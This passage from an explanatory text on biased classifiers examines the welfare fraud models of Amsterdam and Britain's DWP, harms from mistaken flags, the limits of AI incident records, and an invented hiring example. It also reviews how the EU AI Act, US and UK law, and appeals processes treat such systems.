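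Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced their screening. If so, the city could compare the model only with how caseworkers had handled other applicants.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later explained that an algorithm with so much bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

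The people involved drew different lessons. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, thought that Amsterdam might have started with a system that was too complicated, and said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, considered the whole idea wrong. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied.

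Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers who were also biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed and said the council had always thought caseworkers were biased. The journalists at Lighthouse Reports emphasised that improving one measure of fairness, or the results for one group, can make others worse.

Berkers is right that the old process needed fixing too. But the model did not find problems more often than caseworkers did, and that was reason enough to stop, whatever caused the bias. Using the model would have exposed more people to investigation without any clear benefit.

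### Britain's Universal Credit model

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can request an advance if they need money before their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in a public register, describes a learned classifier that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee also receives some control cases, but isn't told which they are and doesn't see the scores. This is a good safeguard against employees simply trusting the classifier.

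The register entry describes the label only as "historic Advances outcome data", with most other details withheld. Coston writes that the label recorded whether a claim contained any inaccuracy, deliberate or not. If so, the model learned to find people who make mistakes as well as people who cheat.

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis from February 2024 had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, gives fuller figures. It counts a referral as correct if the employee declined the advance. Each figure in the table is a ratio to the comparison group, so 2 means twice as likely.

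| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

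If 30% of referrals in the 35–44 group were correct, then about 17% would be correct among people aged 55 to 65, and a request from the older group would be 3.3 times as likely to lead to a mistaken referral. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as referrals of UK nationals, the kind of equality Northpointe claimed for COMPAS. But non-UK nationals still had more than twice as many mistaken referrals per request.

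DWP replied that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. It pointed out that a person makes every decision and that the median delay for approved requests was one day. It also argued that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high referral rate for a group doesn't mean that its members cheat more. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help honest people whose real circumstances match what fraudsters claim. DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

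It considered the results for couples good because both ratios were below 1, but that standard is too weak. If 30% of single-claimant referrals were correct, only about 7% of couple referrals were, so DWP was probably referring far too many couples.

DWP could test for discrimination on only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about the others. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes Amnesty International's objection that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

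DWP also reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample. This ratio doesn't show how many flagged requests are legitimate. If 5% of the requests for advances in the control sample were fraudulent, 14.5% of the flagged ones would be, and most flags would still be wrong. Civil Service World reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, with about 7,000 requests rejected. DWP pays out about £800 million in advances each year.

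In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA accepted DWP's confidential evidence that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". That is compatible with the ratio of 2.27, since other inputs can be related to nationality. Smart Check didn't use nationality either, but its first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

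### Four kinds of harm

The most visible harm is the loss of money or liberty. The Dutch parents had to repay money they had already spent, and a British claimant who is refused an advance may have nothing to live on until the first payment. Outside welfare, a wrong score can keep a defendant in jail. Compensation can replace the money, but it may come too late to prevent debt or eviction.

A second harm is that people under investigation have to prove their innocence. They may have to produce bank statements, attend meetings and wait for payments while officials check. The Pulitzer Center reports that auditors in Rotterdam found people could not tell whether the model had flagged them, which made it hard to challenge the reason for their investigation. DWP's median delay of one day suggests that this burden is usually small for advances. But a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases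 take, and DWP's figure leaves out honest people whose requests it wrongly declined.

Treating people as suspects harms them even if they keep every payment. Investigators in Rotterdam searched one mother's laundry, counted toothbrushes and asked intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint. If her payments continued, a count of wrongly stopped benefits would not include her case.

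The fourth harm is to a group's reputation. If a model learns to associate poor Dutch with fraud because honest mistakes were labelled "fraud", officials can present a language difficulty as scientific evidence of dishonesty. This also harms the reputation of migrants whom the model never flagged, and repaying the people it did flag doesn't undo that harm.

Research on how people experience such errors is limited. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, studied mistakes in image search, such as a program wrongly detecting an oven in a picture of a woman. They first asked 80 people which of 80 objects were stereotypically linked with men or women. Only 13 objects were judged stereotypical by more than half of the people asked about them, and 18 were judged stereotypical by nobody. Researchers who rely on their own intuition can therefore misjudge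 which objects people see as stereotypical. For example, earlier work had treated keyboards as stereotypical, but nobody in this study did.

Wang and colleagues then showed people search results with different kinds of error. People, especially women, found errors that reinforced a stereotype more harmful than other errors, but these errors hardly changed anyone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour in the short term. But men found some errors that violated a stereotype more harmful, such as a program wrongly detecting cosmetics in a picture of a man. The researchers conclude that reported harm can't be the only guide to which errors to fix, since some of it may come from prejudice about how men should look.

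A fraud accusation is far more serious than a bad search result, so these findings don't carry over directly. They do suggest that two mistaken flags can hurt differently, and that a false accusation may feel worse when it repeats a stereotype about the person's group. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly and didn't overcome their basic opposition. An agency therefore can't assume that an appeals process will make a scoring system acceptable to the people it scores.

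### What incident records can show

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases of reported harm from AI systems and identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Such records can show that a kind of harm happens, how it came about and who suffered it, but not how often it happens.

Allmendinger and colleagues count a whole episode as one incident, so a scandal with 35,000 victims can count the same as a chatbot's abusive reply to one student. The databases also define incidents differently. No rate can be calculated, because nobody knows how many systems are in use or how many decisions they affect.

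Many harms go unreported. Companies registered with the American securities regulator reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that involved them. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, explain that developers and users of these systems have little incentive to admit problems, and that the public often doesn't report them either. The database they used relies on media, research, legal and other reports, so an increase in entries could mean more harm or just more attention.

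Welfare scoring systems are especially easy to miss because people may never learn that a score led to their investigation. The journalists asked dozens of cities for their models, and only Rotterdam gave them full access. Rotterdam appears in so many accounts of biased welfare scoring partly because of this openness, so its prominence is little evidence that other cities' models were better.

Agencies could measure much more directly how often they flag people by mistake. Rotterdam investigated some people at random, and DWP sends control cases to its staff. If agencies published how many people they flagged, how many they cleared and how long that took, along with the same figures for a random sample, outsiders could estimate how often innocent people come under suspicion and how much the model adds to that.

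## Withdrawing a classifier, and what the law forbids

An organisation that counts the people its classifier wrongly flags can see that the classifier is failing, but it also needs to know what is causing the errors to decide whether to repair the classifier or withdraw it.

| Fault | Repair | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|
| The input doesn't reveal the trait | None | Always |
| The label measures something else | Retrain on a better label | No available label comes close to the construct |
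| The label records a stereotype | Use recorded events or better-informed raters | Impressions are the only labels available |
| The classifier relies on a shortcut | Collect new data or remove the cue | The classifier does no better than a trivial rule without the cue |
| The prediction doesn't suit the decision | Change the decision | Nobody can say what action the score should inform |

A team that removes a shortcut before checking the label may have to do the work again.

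1. **Stop acting on the score** during the inquiry if a mistake can cost someone money, work or liberty. Keep the records, because people may need them to appeal.
2. **Check the input.** If research has refuted the link between input and trait, withdraw the system now. If the link is contested or untested, allow one test, and write down the pass mark and the deadline beforehand. Without a deadline, a vendor can always propose another dataset.
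3. **Check the label, then look for shortcuts, then examine the decision.** Repair what the table says is repairable.
4. **Compare the repaired system with the process it would replace.** Amsterdam's Smart Check failed this comparison.
5. **Clean up after a withdrawal.** Delete the scores from people's files, find any other system that uses them, tell the people affected and decide their cases again.

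### A bus company's video score

In an invented example, a bus company buys software that scores applicants for driving jobs from a two-minute video and an application form. The company rejects the lowest-scoring quarter. The vendor trained the software on 600 of the company's drivers, half from a northern depot and half from a southern one, and labelled a driver "safe" if no passenger complained in the driver's first year. The video score has an AUC of 0.72 on held-out drivers.

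Collisions don't fall, so the company stops rejecting people by score and first examines the classifier's input, a short video of each person talking to a camera. Nobody can name a sign of safe driving that such a video would show, but no study has ruled one out. The company therefore allows one test and will keep the video only if scores based on it reach an AUC of 0.60 within six months.

Complaints are the wrong label because they depend on the route and the passengers. The company replaces them with at-fault collisions and compares drivers on similar routes.

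It then finds a shortcut in the setting of the videos, which reveals each driver's depot. The northern depot filmed its drivers in a training room, and the southern depot filmed them in a parked bus. In the north, which has quiet rural routes, 80% of drivers had no complaints, compared with 40% in the south. A rule that uses only the depot has an AUC of 0.71, while the video classifier has an AUC of 0.52 within either depot. Almost all of its original 0.72 therefore came from the depot.

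The company retrains the video model on collisions, balances the depots and tests the model on 200 other drivers, all filmed in one room. The AUC is 0.51. Only 40 of these drivers had a collision, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.61, and a weak signal remains possible. But the measured AUC is below the pass mark, and applicants shouldn't bear the burden of a longer search, so the company withdraws the video score.

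The form does better. Past collisions and experience with heavy vehicles are obviously related to driving, and a score based on them predicts collisions with an AUC of 0.66. But the records only show how recruits drove after the standard training. Over the next two years, the company hires 300 high-risk applicants who have passed its driving test and gives a random half of them an extra week of training. In their first year, 27 of the 150 with standard training have an at-fault collision, compared with 12 of the 150 with the extra week. The company now uses the score to decide who gets more training, and invites the applicants whom the video score had ruled out to reapply.

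### Three European bans

The company withdrew the video score because it didn't work, but the law might not have required it to. Most legal rules on classifiers concern a system's purpose, the groups it disadvantages or the claims its vendor makes, so a useless score can comply with all of them.

The European Union comes closest to banning particular predictions. Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act lists prohibited practices, three of which are relevant here.

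The first banned practice is predicting that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car among these characteristics. Developers can't avoid the ban by adding a token fact, because any other information has to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban doesn't apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. It also doesn't cover forecasts about places, companies or administrative offences.

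The second ban covers inferring people's emotions at work and in education. It makes an exception for medical or safety reasons, such as monitoring a pilot's tiredness, an example the European Commission gives. The wording of *Article 5*, "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", seems broad enough to include job interviews.

The third covers systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to infer a person's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a team can still label photographs by race to check whether its training data are balanced. The listed traits do not include honesty, personality or ability.

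Emotion recognition remains legal elsewhere but counts as a "high-risk" use, which carries special duties. Organisations that use it must now inform the people exposed to it, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. Several respondents to an official consultation wanted it banned in migration too. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission saw no immediate need for this, because nobody had shown that the high-risk rules were insufficient. This is a weak reason, since those rules had not yet begun to apply. Scowling is also no more reliable as a sign of anger at a border than in an office.

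### Enforcement and the new dates

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them began to apply only on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, according to the European Commission, member states were still designating the responsible authorities. Breaching the bans, which are in *Chapter II*, can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Because the enforcement powers are new, authorities have had little chance to show how they will interpret words such as "solely". The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

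High-risk systems face duties meant to address risks such as bias, poor accuracy and lack of transparency. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas including employment, education, credit and law enforcement (National Law Review), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

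A vendor that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption for older systems may discourage repairs, because replacing a bad label could count as a significant change and trigger the duties.

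The omnibus also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The change makes it easier to test for unequal errors, though not for validity.

The table shows how the Act would probably apply to systems described earlier, if someone used them on people in the EU.

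| System | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Criminality predicted from a face alone | Banned |
| Sexual orientation predicted from photographs | Banned |
| Emotion scores in job interviews | Banned |
| Personality scores from interview videos or LinkedIn photographs | Allowed, with high-risk duties when used for hiring |
| Lie detection at borders based on emotion | Allowed, with high-risk duties |
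| COMPAS | High-risk, or banned if its inputs count only as profiling |
| Maps of where crime is likely | Outside the crime-prediction ban |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | Disputable |

As the fourth row shows, an employer may not use a face to infer that an applicant is anxious today, but the three bans don't stop it from using a face to infer that the applicant is neurotic by nature. The evidence for the second inference is no better. A separate ban on social scoring mentions personality characteristics, but it concerns evaluations over a period of time, so it may not apply to a single interview.

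Rotterdam's model is a hard case. It resembles a European Commission example in which a tax authority would normally break the ban by using double nationality, place of birth, number of children and opaque inferred data to look for criminal fraud. Rotterdam used similar personal details, but its "fraud" label included honest mistakes, so the city could argue that it was predicting administrative breaches. Stakeholders also told the Commission that the high-risk list doesn't explicitly mention systems that manage access to welfare, and the Commission noted many such suggestions for clarification in later guidelines.

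### American law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 5. An applicant rejected because of a bad classifier usually has to rely on discrimination law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, if a selection method disadvantages people of one race or sex, the employer has to show that the method is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The method's validity therefore matters only after someone has shown the disadvantage. The blue-wall rule rejected equal shares of women and men, so a claim of sex discrimination would fail before the rule's validity was considered. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give cases based on such disadvantages low priority, though individuals can still sue.

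In the leading case, Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley sued a large supplier of hiring software in 2023, claiming that its software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In 2024 the court accepted that a supplier could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its software. In 2025 it let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

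In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These claims allege disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights law didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports the judge's response that this position would perversely expose the California company to the laws of every state and of countries around the world. The ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminated, but a vendor, as well as its customers, could still be held liable for a score.

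Consumer-protection law can apply to a useless product even if the product treats every group alike. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a vendor that claims without evidence that its product measures honesty is an obvious target. The agency can also force a company to withdraw a system, as it did in 2023 when it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

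An older federal law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, goes further and bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff and applicants. Its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and similar devices used to give an opinion on someone's honesty, so software used to judge honesty from an interview may well qualify.

Some states and cities have added their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postal codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply to software that analyses faces or voices in online interviews. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the audit compares selection rates or scores between groups, so a tool that chose applicants at random could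 easily pass.

### Britain and the prediction of murder

British discrimination law has a similar limit. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, give the example of a lender that rejects people for using an Android phone instead of an iPhone. An applicant's phone may reflect their income without showing whether they would repay. The rule still would not be unlawful, because neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected characteristic.

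The law can also forbid acting on an accurate prediction. An employer or insurer may not treat someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex, even if the characteristic does predict risk. Removing the characteristic from the inputs doesn't guarantee compliance, because courts treat an exact proxy, such as pregnancy for sex, as if it were the characteristic itself.

The AI Act does not apply in Britain, where the Ministry of Justice has worked on predicting who will kill. In 2025 the civil-liberties group Statewatch published documents about the ministry's Homicide Prediction Project, since renamed Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment. The ministry described it as research that used existing records on convicted offenders. Statewatch said the data also covered people without convictions and included signs of poor mental health and self-harm.

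Research of this kind can be lawful, but any use on individuals would face a severe base-rate problem. If one person in 1,000 on a list will kill someone, and a classifier correctly classifies 73% of those who will and 73% of those who won't, only about one in 370 of the people it flags will kill someone. The label is also a conviction or a police record, with the faults of such records.

### Should the law ban physiognomic AI?

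Stark and Hutson (2022) argue in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* that American lawmakers should abolish physiognomic AI. They propose declaring it unfair and deceptive in itself, prohibiting it under biometric privacy laws and banning it in places open to the public. A regulator would then not have to disprove each vendor's claims separately. Procedural rules on fairness and transparency, which they consider inadequate here, would also matter less.

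They partly overstate their factual case when they write that these technologies are "no better at prediction than random number generators", since predictions from faces have been clearly better than chance in several studies. But a ban can be justified without this claim. A signal that comes from grooming or camera angles is no basis for judging someone's character, and an accurate predictor of sexual orientation would be more dangerous than a useless one.

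The definition is a more serious difficulty. Stark and Hutson's definition covers any software that infers or ranks a person's body composition, protected status, perceived character, capabilities or future social outcomes from physical or behavioural characteristics. Read literally, this includes a program that estimates body fat from a scan, one that detects a movement disorder from the way a patient walks, and a computer-marked driving test, which infers a capability from behaviour. It could also include an app that tells a blind user that the person opposite appears to be smiling.

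Lawmakers could keep the main protection with a narrower law that forbids organisations to use a face, body or voice to infer character, honesty or criminal tendency when making decisions about a person. The gait program would remain legal because it looks for a disorder that a doctor can diagnose independently. The blind user's app would too, because it describes a visible movement to someone who has chosen to use it and isn't used to make decisions about the other person. The polygraph law shows that legislators can define a prohibited tool by what people infer from it, whatever technology it uses.

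Exceptions also need limits, because an employer could call a mood monitor a safety device. Anyone relying on a medical or safety exception should have to show that the system detects the condition in question in people like those it will monitor. With that requirement, the case for a narrow ban is strong. A broader ban would forbid useful medical tools that are supported by much better evidence than face-reading systems are.

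### Contesting the premise

Where no ban applies, people may still be able to challenge a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their view and to contest the decision. A challenge works best when the mistake is in one person's data. If a bank still lists a debt that an applicant has repaid, the applicant can show the receipt.

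A decision is much harder to contest when every entry in the person's file is correct and the error is in the classifier's premise. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates contesting a past decision from justifying the use of a model at all. Someone who contests a decision has to find the error, whereas a model's developers and the organisations that use it have to justify its use. Huang and Grote treat wrong labels, such as cost in place of health need, as a problem of justification. They are right, because a patient whom the hospital algorithm passed over could not have found the error in their own file. Obermeyer and colleagues found it only by comparing thousands of patients.

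Explanations help in some cases. A counterfactual explanation describes what change would have altered the result, such as earning $5,000 more. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. A job applicant could then resubmit the same interview with a bookshelf in the background and discover that the background affects the score. But a welfare claimant who learns that better Dutch would have lowered their fraud score still can't show that language skill is unrelated to cheating.

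Even when an appeal succeeds, the model continues to flag everyone else in the same position. Many people never appeal, and in Rotterdam they couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. Group lawsuits such as the one against Workday can force a vendor to defend its method, and a regulator can demand validation evidence without waiting for a victim to find the fault.

An organisation can build the same distinction into its appeals process. It should tell people that a classifier was involved, what it predicts and what its label records. A caseworker can handle appeals about a wrong entry. Appeals that dispute the classifier's premise should go to someone with the power to suspend the system, who should require its owners to produce evidence that the association is sound. If they can't, the organisation should reopen every decision that relied on the score, including decisions about people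 who never complained.
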